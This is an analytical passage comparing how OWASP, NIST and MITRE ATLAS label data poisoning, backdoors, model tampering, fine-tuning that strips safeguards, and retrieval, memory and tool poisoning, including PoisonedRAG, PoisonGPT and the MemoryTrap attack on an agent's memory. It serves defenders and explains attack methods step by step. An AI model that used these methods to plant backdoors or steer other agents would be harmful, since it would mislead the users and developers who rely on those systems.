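None of these accounts gives separate vote and incident places for poisoning, and its final rank doesn't reveal them. If OWASP had simply taken a weighted average of each entry's two places, an entry that was fourth in the vote and eighth in the record would score 5 (0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8). So would an entry that was sixth in the vote and second in the record (0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2). Yet if the record is a fair guide, practitioners would be overrating the first risk and underrating the second.

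OWASP probably didn't average ranks in this way. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best in the record, so it would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11, or 3.5. Invicti reports that the vote and the record fully agree on sensitive information disclosure. If both ranked it second, it would have scored about 2 and taken first place, but prompt injection came first. The project may have combined scores instead of ranks, so that a large enough lead in the vote could offset a low score in the record.

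Invicti's account supports only weak conclusions about poisoning. It lists sensitive information disclosure as the only entry on which the vote and the record fully match, so they presumably differ at least a little on poisoning. That difference was probably smaller than those for prompt injection and misinformation, the only two that Invicti names as sharp.

The drop from fourth to fifth in 2026 is even weaker evidence. Excessive agency, the risk of giving an AI system more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs, rose from sixth to third and pushed both the supply chain and poisoning down a place. No other entry overtook poisoning. The drop reflects greater concern about AI agents, so it is a poor reason to cut the budget for checking training data.

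### Why incident counts may understate poisoning

An attack appears in OWASP's record as poisoning only if someone notices that a model is misbehaving, traces the fault to its training data and reports it in a public database with enough detail for a classifier to categorize it.

Two equally common problems could differ tenfold in a public count if one is harder to notice and trace. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers poison 200 models. The victims notice a problem in 20 cases, trace ten of them to the training data, and publish one in five of those, which adds two cases to the public count. Now suppose that 200 other models give harmful wrong answers with no attacker involved. Users notice 100 of these, since the answers are in front of them, and nobody has to trace a cause. If they also publish one in five, that adds 20 cases.

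Backdoors are especially likely to go undetected. When the spammer's advertisement reaches an inbox, the customer deletes it and perhaps complains about the filter. Every filter misses some spam, so the company has little reason to suspect its training data.

Public vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in software products so that the people who use them can install a fix. A company that finds 30 bad messages in its private training set has no product to list and no customers who need a patch, and it may have good commercial reasons to keep quiet.

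A poisoning incident can also fall under another heading. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), an article on a French-language security site, describes a diagram in the 2026 edition that arranges the ten risks in concentric rings. Prompt injection, the supply chain and poisoning are in the outer ring, as ways into a system. The middle ring holds risks that make an attack worse, such as excessive agency. Misinformation, sensitive information disclosure and unbounded consumption are at the center, as the final harms.

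The list therefore ranks causes and effects against each other, although one incident can include both. In the first scenario of OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry, an attacker manipulates training data to spread misinformation. If the victim reports only that its model gave customers false answers, a classifier would probably choose misinformation. ReversingLabs doesn't report how the classifiers treated incidents that fit two entries, or how often they made mistakes. Counting every poisoned download under the supply chain, for example, would raise the supply chain count and lower the poisoning count without any change in the attacks.

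### Why votes may overstate it

It's also possible that practitioners worry about poisoning more than it deserves. Mend.io, which sells AI security tools, argues in its post *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that practitioners are attuned to risks that involve an attacker, such as injection, leakage and poisoning. The post claims that the most expensive failures in the incident record involved no attacker, only a model that was wrong and something else that relied on its answer.

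The argument about voters is plausible, since security teams are people whose job is to think about attackers. The claim about expense is less well supported, because the published accounts describe how OWASP sorted incidents but don't give the cost of each one. The evidence is also about misinformation, and voters may have underrated misinformation without overrating poisoning.

A better reason for doubt is that much of the public evidence comes from researchers. The 2025 entry cites PoisonGPT, the study of poisoned web datasets and a paper by the AI company Anthropic on models trained to hide their behavior. In all three, researchers created or tested the danger themselves. There are a few real cases, such as Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016. Another reference describes attacks on data scientists through malicious models on Hugging Face, but these used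 code hidden in model files, which is a different problem from corrupted training. A practitioner who has read many striking demonstrations could easily overestimate how often criminals carry out such attacks.

Voters may also have commercial interests. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, points out that Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company, and advises readers to bear this in mind. The project's sponsors include several other security firms. None of this shows that anyone inflated the rank of poisoning, but it is a reason to check the vote against other evidence.

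### OWASP's answer

The project's leaders accept that public counts can mislead. They attribute the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", meaning that companies work hard to block it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Infosecurity Magazine quotes them as concluding that the count "understates the risk".

This may be true of prompt injection. But if we read a high count as a sign that a risk is serious and a low count as a sign that people are defending against it, no count could lower a risk's rank. The explanation would be more convincing with independent evidence, such as a much higher rate of successful attacks at companies with weak defenses.

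It also doesn't transfer easily to poisoning. A company that filters prompts can often see and count the attacks it blocks, but a company that bought a clean dataset doesn't know whether anybody tried to poison it. If the count for poisoning is low, that seems more likely to be due to poor detection than good defense, and the right response would be to look harder for attacks.

Giving the vote three-quarters of the weight partly protects poisoning's ranking from that problem. Practitioners may know of incidents that their employers never published, and they can judge how easy an attack would be before anybody has tried it. But they can't count attacks that nobody has detected, so they are also guessing about dormant backdoors. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, says the two sources measure different things. The vote reflects what practitioners worry about,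 while the record reflects harm that has already happened. Averaging them produces a reasonable order for a checklist, but fifth place isn't an estimate of how often poisoning occurs or how much damage it does.

In the ring diagram, attacks move inward from the outer ring. The diagram suggests another way to use the list, in which defenders start at the center by deciding which final harm they most need to avoid. On Eric's reading, which of the ten risks to fix first therefore depends on the company. A firm that rents a finished model and never trains it might reasonably leave most of the risks in the poisoning entry to its supplier. The spam company retrains on mail that any stranger can send, so poisoning could well come first for it.

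## Do the three frameworks give the same attack the same label?

Suppose the spam company starts a log of attacks on AI models, including ones that researchers staged, with a column for each framework's label. The labels match fairly well when an attacker tampers with training data, less well when somebody alters the model itself, and worst when a customer removes the safeguards from a model he is paying to use.

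The NIST column uses the numbers that Vassilev and colleagues give to each type of attack, such as NISTAML.023 (.023 for short) for backdoor poisoning. They group the attacks by what the attacker violates. An availability violation makes the system less useful in general, an integrity violation makes it give wrong answers, and a privacy violation exposes information. Supply chain attacks have their own group, although a supply chain is a route into a system rather than something an attacker violates. Predictive and generative AI have separate lists, and some attacks appear in only one. The generative AI list also has a group for misuse, meaning uses that the system's owner has tried to prevent.

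The ATLAS labels below come from edition 2026.07. The OWASP labels are for 2026 and are based on the assumption that the definition of poisoning has changed little since 2025, as Eric's summary suggests. MITRE has coded two of the five attacks itself. The other labels come from applying each definition to the facts, so another analyst could reasonably choose different labels.

### Expired domains

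The spammer who bought an expired domain was copying the attack in MITRE's web dataset case, which comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues. They calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have taken control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two public collections of captioned images, for $60. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

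The researchers didn't poison anything, so the NIST number depends on what an attacker would have put on the domains. Images meant to make a model worse in general would be Data Poisoning (.013). Images meant to make it misread one company's logo would be Targeted Poisoning (.024), and images containing a trigger would be .023.

Like the spammer, the buyer of a domain can't change the labels, which here are the captions, so an analyst could add Clean-label Poisoning (.012) if the model sorts images into categories. The generative AI list has no clean-label entry, so .012 wouldn't apply if somebody used the same 40,000 images to train an image generator.

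In ATLAS, the main label for the poisoning is T0020 whatever the attacker's goal, and the other steps have the same entries as in the spammer's attack. OWASP again classifies the attack under both poisoning (LLM05:2026) and the supply chain (LLM04:2026).

All three frameworks classify this attack as poisoned training data, but the NIST number doesn't show how the data arrived. An analyst who wants every attack that came through a supplier can search the log for T0010 or LLM04. A search for NIST's supply chain group would miss this attack, because NIST's index lists only model poisoning in that group. The NIST report is inconsistent, since its chapter on generative AI discusses data poisoning in the section on supply chain attacks.

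### 250 documents

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *A Small Number of Samples Can Poison LLMs of Any Size*. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text to which they had added documents designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 of these documents, but not reliably with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up a much smaller share of its data, but the attack needed about the same number of them.

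That is a good reason to be careful with percentages like 0.01%. In a collection of 400 million items, 250 items are about 0.00006%. The two studies used different kinds of model and data, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a company that only worries about poison above some percentage could easily miss a backdoor. Gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and the 250-document study didn't establish that the same number would be enough for a subtler behavior, or for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. None of the labels in the three frameworks includes the number of documents an attacker needed.

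The NIST number is .023, Backdoor Poisoning, but the group is harder to choose because a model that produces gibberish is less useful, which sounds like an availability violation. The best group is probably integrity, with a note that the attacker's aim was disruption. For generative AI, NIST lists backdoors under integrity and privacy but not availability, and the model still works normally for anyone who doesn't use the trigger.

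In ATLAS, planting the documents is T0020 and using the trigger is T0043.004, although MITRE restricts T0043.004 to predictive AI. The researchers described their backdoor as a denial-of-service attack, so an analyst might also choose Denial of AI Service (T0029). However, MITRE uses that entry for floods of requests and inputs that waste computing power, not for a model that answers promptly with nonsense.

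OWASP's poisoning entry, LLM05:2026, clearly applies because it includes both pre-training data and backdoors. The experiment involved no supplier, because the researchers poisoned their own training data. A company that built a chatbot on a model that a real attacker had poisoned this way would have reason to add LLM04:2026, since the backdoor would have come with a supplier's product.

### PoisonGPT

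Mithril Security made PoisonGPT by editing a model's parameters, so the NIST label is Model Poisoning (.051), in the supply chain group. Targeted Poisoning (.024) also describes the result, because the edit changed a single fact. But .051 makes it clear that the attacker needed control of the model, not of its data.

For anyone who downloaded the model, the ATLAS column should also include AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (T0010.003), alongside T0018.000 and T0115.001. MITRE notes in that entry that victims most often fine-tune such a model on a smaller private dataset. A company that did this with PoisonGPT could inspect all of its own training examples and find nothing wrong.

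Under OWASP, LLM04:2026 applies to PoisonGPT because the developer trusted a model from a stranger. LLM05:2026 is less certain because its name and definition don't match, so analysts may disagree about whether to add it. Adding it is better, even though it stretches the definition. Without it, PoisonGPT has the same OWASP label as a software library with an ordinary security flaw, and nobody reading the log could tell that the model itself had changed.

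### A dishonest partner

In federated learning, several parties train one model without pooling their data. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting changes, called an update, to a server that combines the updates. Suppose ten mail companies build a spam filter this way so that none has to show its customers' mail to a competitor.

One number in the filter sets how strongly the word "prize" counts toward spam. Nine of the ten companies send 2 for this number. If the tenth also sends 2, the average is 2, but if it sends −18, the average is 0 and "prize" no longer counts as evidence of spam.

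The tenth company could also corrupt its own mail collection instead of its update, by adding hundreds of fake messages about prizes as legitimate mail. Training honestly on that collection might produce an update of −2, which would lower the average only to 1.6. The effect is smaller, but −2 looks much less suspicious than −18.

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues showed that a participant chosen for a single round of training could plant a backdoor in the shared model.

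An analyst using NIST's categories would label the altered update as model poisoning and the fake mail as data poisoning. The server can't always tell them apart. It receives only the number −2, which could come from fake messages, an altered update, or a company whose customers really do get a lot of mail about prizes. The companies chose federated learning to keep their mail private, so nobody else can check the tenth company's mail. The analyst may have to record both labels in the log.

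Even when the analyst knows that somebody altered the update, NIST has more than one number for model poisoning. For a predictive model like this filter, the number is .011 if the attacker wanted to ruin the filter and .026 if he wanted to get certain spam through. If the ten companies were training a language model, the only number available would be .051, in the supply chain group. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide to known attacks, criticizes NIST for giving model poisoning three numbers. It argues that such overlaps make the taxonomy less practical, and it sorts attacks by technical method instead. That makes the dishonest partner's attack simpler to classify, because sending −18 is the same method whatever he wants and whatever kind of model he is attacking.

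ATLAS makes a similar division to NIST's. The fake mail falls under T0020, and the altered update fits T0018.000, which includes interference with a model's training. Neither entry mentions federated learning.

OWASP's list doesn't cover the shared spam filter, but if the companies were training a language model, LLM05:2026 would be the natural choice. OWASP's 2025 entry on poisoning mentioned federated learning only as a defense, in its advice on testing a model's robustness. A separate guide, OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats*, warns that training a model with outside partners can reduce some risks, for example by spreading out the training data, but gives attackers more openings and increases the threat of data poisoning. A company that read only the 2025 entry might adopt federated learning to protect against poisoning without checking who its partners are.

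### A customer who removes the safeguards

Before releasing language models, developers train them to refuse certain requests. Many then let customers fine-tune the models through an online service, or publish the parameters so that anybody can. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues warn in *One Step to the Side* (2026) that fine-tuning on harmful data can often remove the safeguards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning on harmless data could accidentally weaken them too, though to a lesser extent. If a model stops refusing requests, that therefore doesn't prove anybody intended it.

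Suppose the spam company lets customers fine-tune its language model, and one of them deliberately trains his copy to write the scam messages it used to refuse. The other four attacks threaten people who rely on a model without knowing that somebody has tampered with it. Here the user tampered with the model himself, and the victims are the people who receive his scams and, to some extent, the company whose rules he broke.

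Kiribuchi and colleagues call this adversarial fine-tuning. In their 2025 survey, they found no counterpart for it in either the NIST report or ATLAS.

That is still nearly true for NIST, because the March 2025 edition remains the current one. The customer's goal is misuse (NISTAML.04), but the only attack in that group is prompt injection, which he didn't use. Model Poisoning (NISTAML.051) describes what he did to the parameters, but it is a supply chain attack, and he hasn't supplied anything to anyone. In discussing attackers who can change a model, Vassilev and colleagues mention fine-tuning that removes its refusals, but they don't give it a number. The best an analyst can do is write NISTAML.04 and describe the method in words.

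ATLAS now has a label for this attack, LLM Jailbreak (T0054), and MITRE gives fine-tuning to reduce refusals as an example. One of the entry's references dates from January 2026, so MITRE has revised at least part of the entry since the survey.

The new wording doesn't quite cover the spam company's customer, though. MITRE applies this kind of jailbreak to open models and to cases where the attacker gains full access to the model, but a customer who sends examples to a fine-tuning service changes the parameters without ever seeing them. Read strictly, T0054 includes someone who downloads an open model and removes its safeguards, but not someone who does the same thing through a provider's paid service. This distinction has no obvious purpose, and MITRE probably doesn't intend it, since the entry's opening lines mention modified parameters without any such limit.

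Poison AI Model (T0018.000) has no such restriction, since it covers changing a model's behavior through further fine-tuning. Read literally, T0020 also fits, because the customer chose fine-tuning data to introduce unsafe behavior. But an analyst who saw T0020 in the log would probably assume somebody had corrupted data the company relied on. The clearest record lists T0054 for the result and T0018.000 for the method.

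The choice of identifier also affects how serious the evidence looks. MITRE grades T0054 as Realized but T0018.000 as only Demonstrated, so someone who summarizes the log by grade could report the same fine-tuning either as a proven criminal method or as something that only red teams have done.

A bank whose customers received the scams would instead record the altered model as a tool that the scammer acquired. MITRE lists this as Obtain Capabilities: Generative AI (T0016.002), an entry that mentions models fine-tuned to remove their guardrails.

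Sources disagree about where OWASP's 2026 edition puts "fine-tuning subversion", so its position is unclear. Invicti and Help Net Security put it in the poisoning entry, but a glossary page from the security company CyberSaint, *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, puts it under Hidden Context Exposure. That entry seems to have replaced System Prompt Leakage, since the other nine names on the 2025 list all reappear in 2026. Fine-tuning fits poorly in an entry about a model's hidden instructions, so Invicti and Help Net Security are more likely to be right.

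Even then, LLM05:2026 may not cover the customer, because neither source explains the phrase. The 2025 definition included manipulating fine-tuning data in ways that lead to harmful outputs, so LLM05 is a defensible but uncertain label.

In ordinary language, removing the safeguards from one's own copy isn't really poisoning, because nobody is deceived about the model. But if the customer offers the altered copy to other people as the original, he is doing much the same thing as Mithril Security did with PoisonGPT, and .051, T0115.001 and LLM04:2026 all apply.

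| Attack | NIST (March 2025) | ATLAS (2026.07) | OWASP (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domains | .013, .023 or .024, depending on the poison; .012 possible for predictive AI | T0008.002, T0115.000, T0010.002, T0020 | LLM05 and LLM04 |
| 250 documents | .023 | T0020, T0043.004 (platform doesn't match) | LLM05 |
| PoisonGPT | .051 | T0018.000, T0115.001, T0010.003 | LLM04, probably LLM05 |
| Dishonest partner who alters an update | .011 or .026 for predictive AI, .051 for generative AI | T0018.000 | LLM05 for a language model, otherwise none |
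| Customer who removes safeguards | .04, with no number for the method | T0054, T0018.000 | Perhaps LLM05 |

### What the frameworks agree on

All three frameworks cover backdoors and describe training data as something an attacker may be able to reach. They also describe external data as a main route for poisoning. OWASP's 2025 entry warns that the risks are particularly high with external sources, and MITRE calls data "a key vector of supply chain compromise".

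The three frameworks aren't fully independent, because their publishers draw on much of the same research. OWASP's 2025 entry cites a MITRE case study, for example, and both OWASP and MITRE use the work on PoisonGPT and poisoned web datasets. If researchers have overlooked a kind of poisoning, all three frameworks could easily omit it too.

### Differences in wording

Some apparent disagreements between the frameworks are only differences in wording. For example, NIST's Data Poisoning and MITRE's Training Data Poisoning mostly cover the same acts, so an analyst who knows both terms can use them interchangeably.

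The word "integrity" is more likely to mislead, because the frameworks use it differently. OWASP's 2025 entry describes data poisoning as an integrity attack, because tampering with training data makes a model less accurate. NIST lists data poisoning under both integrity and availability. The attacker who pasted office words into spam ruined the filter for everybody. NIST classifies that as an availability violation, OWASP's wording makes it an integrity attack, and ATLAS puts the damage under Erode AI Model Integrity.

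The three publishers agree on what happened to the filter. But if the spam company searches its log for "integrity", it will find the office-word attack under only two of the three frameworks. Describing the effect in the log, such as "the filter blocked legitimate mail", avoids the problem.

### Differences that change the record

Other differences determine what information the log contains. NIST separates poisoning by its goal, so the attack on Marlow Paper is .024 and the backdoor with three rare words is .023. ATLAS classifies the poisoning as T0020 in both cases, and OWASP classifies it as LLM05. A company that recorded only OWASP entries couldn't count its backdoors later. With ATLAS, it could count only those where somebody had also noticed the trigger and recorded T0043.004.

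A log with only NIST numbers would omit the steps the attacker took. For example, .023 doesn't show whether the attacker bought a domain, bribed a labeler or joined a federated learning project. ATLAS can record at least some of these steps. OWASP's entries name neither the goal nor the steps, although LLM04 and LLM05 together indicate that the poison came from a supplier.

The frameworks also differ in how they separate attacks on data from attacks on the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists three openings that fine-tuning gives attackers: training data, parameter updates and reusable components. NIST separates data poisoning from model poisoning and further divides model poisoning by goal and route. MITRE has separate but overlapping entries for the two. OWASP combines them in one entry, so an analyst can classify an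 attack without guessing whether a dishonest partner altered the data or the model on his own computers. However, a developer can't tell from that entry whether to inspect the data or replace the model.

These choices affect even simple counts. Suppose a manager asks how many of the five attacks were poisoning. If the dishonest partner altered his update, the count under NIST's numbering is four, with two cases of data poisoning and two of model poisoning. In ATLAS, T0020 alone gives two, and adding T0018.000 brings the total to five. Under OWASP, the count could be anywhere from two to five, depending on whether the analyst uses the entry's name or its definition, what kind of model the ten mail companies were training, and what "fine-tuning subversion" means.

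Supply chain attacks are harder to count because each framework treats the supply chain differently. NIST uses it to group attacks, MITRE lists it as a way of getting into a system, and OWASP lists it as a risk. Using ATLAS or OWASP, the manager would count two supply chain attacks, the expired domains and PoisonGPT. Using NIST's index, he would count only PoisonGPT, because the domains attack has a data poisoning number. If the mail companies were training a language model, NIST's count would also be two, but it would include the dishonest partner's attack instead of the expired domains.

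The spam company can avoid most of these problems by adding a column to its log that describes in plain language what the attacker changed, who trained the model, how the poison arrived and what the model did afterwards. When one of the frameworks changes its entries, an analyst can use the description to choose new labels, because it contains details that a label such as "LLM05" leaves out.

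## Does tampering with retrieved documents, memory or tools count as data poisoning?

The spam company still has to decide how to log the rewritten note that called Marlow Paper a fraud. Under NIST's definition, the note isn't poisoning. MITRE calls such an attack poisoning but classifies it separately from training data poisoning. OWASP's wording allows a developer to file it as data poisoning, though other OWASP entries fit too.

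### What the attacker changes

A language model's answer depends on its parameters and on its context, which is all the text it receives for that answer. The context can include the user's question, the developer's instructions, retrieved documents, saved memories, descriptions of the available tools and the results those tools return.

Data poisoning changes the model's parameters, so every later answer comes from the altered model, even after the developer deletes the bad data. Run-time poisoning acts through the context and affects only the answers for which the system retrieves the bad item. If someone deletes that item and no copies remain, the next answer should be normal.

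An analyst who doesn't know whether the model or its context was tampered with can ask the model the same question without documents, memories or tools. If the wrong answer disappears, the context is more likely the cause. The test can mislead, though, because a backdoored model also behaves normally without its trigger, and the trigger may have been in one of the documents the analyst removed.

### A false refund policy

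Suppose the spam company runs a support chatbot that answers questions using a folder of help pages. Customers have 30 days to ask for a refund. A disgruntled contractor with access to the folder adds a page with a 365-day refund limit.

The system splits the pages into passages and converts each into an embedding. When a customer asks a question, the system fetches the three passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. The contractor therefore opens his page with the question that customers type most often, "How long do I have to ask for a refund?" His passage gets a similarity score of 0.93, and the real policy gets 0.81.

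The model receives both passages and might detect that they conflict. So the contractor adds two more pages that open with the same sentence, and his three passages take all three places. The model never receives the real policy, so it tells customers that they have 365 days, accurately repeating the passages it received.

Zou, Geng and colleagues tested this kind of attack in *PoisonedRAG* (2024), which the security vendor PointGuard AI cites in its glossary page *OWASP ASI06*. They chose a set of questions and a wrong answer for each, then wrote texts with two parts. The first part was meant to get the text retrieved, and the second to get the model to give the wrong answer. In the simpler version of the attack, the first part was just the question.

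When attackers added five such texts per question to a database of millions, the model gave the answer they had chosen about 90% of the time. The system normally retrieved five texts per question, so the attackers could supply all of them, as the contractor did.

Five texts is far fewer than the 250 documents in Anthropic's backdoor experiment, but they affect only one question. Controlling the answers to 100 questions would take 500 texts, while a backdoor can work on any prompt that contains its trigger. The five-text attack also requires the ability to add texts to the database, which is realistic for a public wiki but much less so for a folder that only three employees can edit.

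Suppose the company finds out when a customer asks for his money back after eight months. An analyst checks the chatbot's log of the pages it fetched for each answer, finds the contractor's three pages, deletes them and updates the index. By the afternoon the chatbot again gives the refund period as 30 days. The log also lists 140 conversations in which the chatbot fetched those pages, so the company can write to those customers.

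Now suppose nobody notices the problem before June, when the company fine-tunes its model on 5,000 old support conversations to make it sound more like the staff. The 140 bad conversations are among them. Someone deletes the contractor's pages in July, but the model may still answer "365 days" because it was trained on 140 examples of that answer.

How often it would do so is hard to predict. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a guide from another security vendor, cites a *Nature Medicine* study in which replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. The bad conversations are 2.8% of the company's fine-tuning set, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because they describe different training data and different kinds of falsehood.

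The error is also harder to find than in the spring. When the system fetches the real policy, the model will probably follow it, so a tester who asks about refunds may see nothing wrong. The error appears when the search fails or a customer words the question oddly. The retrieval log no longer helps because there is no bad page in it. The company has to remove the 140 conversations and fine-tune again from the earlier version of the model.

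The NIST and ATLAS labels change when the required repair changes. The false pages are indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) under NIST and RAG Poisoning (T0070) in ATLAS. After the fine-tuning, the closest entries are NIST's Targeted Poisoning (NISTAML.024) and ATLAS's Training Data Poisoning (T0020). OWASP's poisoning entry, LLM05:2026, can cover both stages, so someone reading a log with only OWASP labels couldn't tell that deleting the pages was no longer enough to fix the problem.

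The contractor may not have known that the company would train on its conversations, so it is debatable whether the second stage is an attack or an accident. The model needs the same repair in both cases.

### NIST's treatment of poisoned knowledge bases

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from indirect prompt injection by whether the attacker controls training data or something the model reads while running. Their index for generative AI lists both Data Poisoning (.013) and Indirect Prompt Injection (.015) under availability and integrity. Only Indirect Prompt Injection is also listed under privacy, because a planted document may cause a model to reveal a user's information.

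The report does use the word "poisoning" for retrieval in its discussion of indirect prompt injection, which lists poisoned knowledge bases as a technique and cites PoisonedRAG. An analyst who searches the report for "poisoning" will find attacks like the contractor's, but should still record this one as indirect prompt injection (.015).

That number fits the refund pages better than its name does. "Prompt injection" suggests a hidden command, such as an instruction to forward a customer's emails. The contractor's pages contain only a false statement, placed where the model retrieves facts, so an analyst who searched the folder for suspicious instructions would not find it.

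NIST's index has no separate entries for memory or tools. A false memory that enters through a web page falls under Indirect Prompt Injection (.015), while one that the attacker types into the chat falls under Prompt Injection (.018). These categories don't distinguish an attack that corrupts a single answer from one that corrupts six months of answers.

### ATLAS and the place of the tampering

MITRE has separate entries for each place where an attacker might tamper with a model's context. RAG Poisoning (T0070) explicitly covers false information as well as hidden instructions, so it applies to the refund pages.

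False RAG Entry Injection (T0071) is a variant in which the attacker hides a fake document inside a real one. Suppose the help folder includes customer reviews. An attacker writes a review containing text laid out like a separate search result, titled "Refund policy" and with a recent date. When the system fetches the review, the model treats that text as a second document. MITRE notes that this technique gets past tools that monitor the data and that nobody can delete the fake document directly. It has no entry of its own in the database, so an analyst has to find the review that contains it.

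AI Agent Context Poisoning (T0080) has one sub-technique for memory that lasts across conversations (T0080.000) and another for a single long thread (T0080.001). In MITRE's example of thread poisoning, one malicious message in a Slack channel with many members affects how an agent later responds to everyone else in the channel.

MITRE classifies attacks through tools by whether the tool itself is malicious. Suppose the chatbot has a tool that looks up a customer's orders. If somebody falsifies the order records, the tool works correctly but returns false data, and the entry is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (T0099). If whoever runs the tool deliberately makes it return false data, the entry is AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Runtime Response (T0110.002). The model may receive exactly the same text in both cases, so the analyst has to examine the tool and the records behind it to choose a label. The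 company needs the same information to decide whether to correct the records or remove the tool.

Tool poisoning has two other forms. In the first (T0110.000), the attacker tampers with the description that tells the model what a tool does. An agent may read the descriptions of all its connected tools at once, so a malicious description can change how the agent uses a different, trusted tool, even if it never calls the malicious one. The user may also see a shorter description than the model does, so checking the version on the screen may not reveal the tampering.

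In the other form (T0110.001), the attacker changes the tool's code. MITRE gives the example of an email tool that sends the requested message and silently adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. This attack can work without the model reading anything false, so it isn't run-time poisoning in the sense used here, although MITRE's name for it includes the word "poisoning".

MITRE grades Tool Poisoning as Realized overall, but only one of its three forms, tampering with a tool's code, has that grade. Tampering with a tool's description is graded Demonstrated, and dishonest tool responses are graded only Feasible. The overall grade therefore doesn't prove that criminals mislead models through the models' own tools.

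The grades for retrieved documents are also easy to misread, because the same attack can fit two entries with different grades. If the refund chatbot searches its folder automatically before every answer, the obvious entry is T0070, which is graded Demonstrated. If the company rebuilds the chatbot as an agent that decides when to call a search tool, T0099 also fits, since its targets include knowledge bases and search indexes, but it is graded only Feasible. The evidence would then look weaker even though the contractor's pages and the wrong answers were the same.

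### OWASP's overlapping entries

The refund pages become embedding data when the system indexes them, so tampering with them falls under OWASP's 2025 definition of poisoning. Eric's summary of the 2026 edition also suggests this classification, since it mentions poisoning when a RAG system takes in documents.

The 2025 entry also recommends keeping information supplied by users in a vector database, which stores embeddings, so that developers can adjust it without retraining the model. This is sensible advice for recovery, because deleting a record takes much less work than retraining. But it also puts more of what users write where the model will later read it. A company that follows the advice needs to control who can write to the database and check what they add.

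OWASP has a separate entry for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings in RAG systems. In 2025 it was LLM08, and its risks included poisoned data and leaks between customers who share a database. It is LLM09 in 2026, and Invicti reports that its scope hasn't changed, so it still seems to overlap with the poisoning entry.

One workable division is to use LLM05 for false content and LLM09 for a database flaw that let the content in or exposed it. The contractor had permission to edit the folder, so LLM05 alone would be enough. If a flaw had let any customer write to the shared index, the company would also need LLM09, because deleting the pages wouldn't stop another customer from adding more. Cyber Security News reports that the 2026 edition advises developers to check access to vector databases and RAG pipelines before creating embeddings.

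OWASP publishes another list for AI agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, whose sixth entry, ASI06, is Memory & Context Poisoning. According to Cyber Security News, the 2026 edition of the LLM list distinguishes between a model that is one component of an application and a model that acts. Teams should use both lists when a model has tools, lasting memory and permission to act.

By that rule, a chatbot that only answers questions about refunds needs the LLM list, and one that also remembers customers and issues refunds needs both lists. The same false page could then have three OWASP labels: LLM05, LLM09 and ASI06. PointGuard AI's examples for ASI06 include data leaking between customers through a vector database, which the vector entry also covers.

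Poisoned tools fit better under the agentic list's supply chain entry, ASI04, because the company usually gets the tool from someone else. OWASP does use the word "poisoning" for them on another page, *MCP Tool Poisoning*, which MITRE cites in its entry on tool descriptions. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to tools.

### A memory that outlived the project

Memory makes run-time poisoning last longer. Microsoft's *AI recommendation poisoning* (2026) explains that assistants now save users' preferences, details of past work and standing instructions, such as a request to cite sources in every summary. An attacker who adds a false fact or an instruction to that memory can influence later conversations. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) adds that a planted memory can take effect after its original context is gone, when the user is less likely to be on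 guard.

Researchers at the technology company Cisco demonstrated this on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and named the flaw MemoryTrap. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes the attack:

1. A developer copies a software project from the internet and asks the agent for help.
2. The agent notices that some packages the project depends on are missing and suggests installing them.
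3. The developer approves the installation, which is a routine step.
4. The malicious content spreads from the project to the agent's lasting memory and to its global hooks, which are scripts that run at set points in the agent's work.
5. Because Claude Code placed users' memories in its system prompt, the instructions that a model treats as especially trustworthy, the content could steer the agent in later sessions and in unrelated projects, even after the computer restarted.

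Deleting the project would not have removed the poisoned memory. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. OWASP's post calls this the right fix for the attack path Cisco found, but warns that other products may trust their memories too readily.

The demonstration shows that the route existed in a widely used product. The post gives no success rate, and the demonstration doesn't show whether criminals have used the route. The post's author works at Cisco and co-leads the ASI06 entry, so the claim that MemoryTrap is a clear case of ASI06 isn't an independent test of the category. The claim still seems fair, because the lasting effect came from stored content that the agent kept treating as trusted.

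In ATLAS, the poisoned memory falls under T0080.000. The altered hooks fit Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081), which covers changes that affect every agent using the same settings. NIST's .015 covers the planted text but not the installed package, which ran on the developer's computer like any other malicious software. The NIST report leaves such software to other taxonomies. An analyst who recorded only .015 might clear the memory and leave the hooks in place.

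The table gives the closest labels for each kind of tampering, with MITRE's grades in brackets. Several of the NIST and OWASP labels, especially those for tools, are judgments based on broad definitions.

| What the attacker changes | NIST (March 2025) | ATLAS (2026.07) | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in a retrieval index | .015 | T0070 (Demonstrated) | LLM05:2026, perhaps LLM09:2026 |
| An agent's memory | .015, or .018 if the attacker types it in | T0080.000 (Demonstrated) | ASI06 |
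| Records behind an honest tool | .015 | T0099 (Feasible) | Probably ASI06 |
| A tool's description | .015 | T0110.000 (Demonstrated) | ASI04 |
| A tool's responses | .015 | T0110.002 (Feasible) | ASI04 |
| A tool's code | None | T0110.001 (Realized) | ASI04 |
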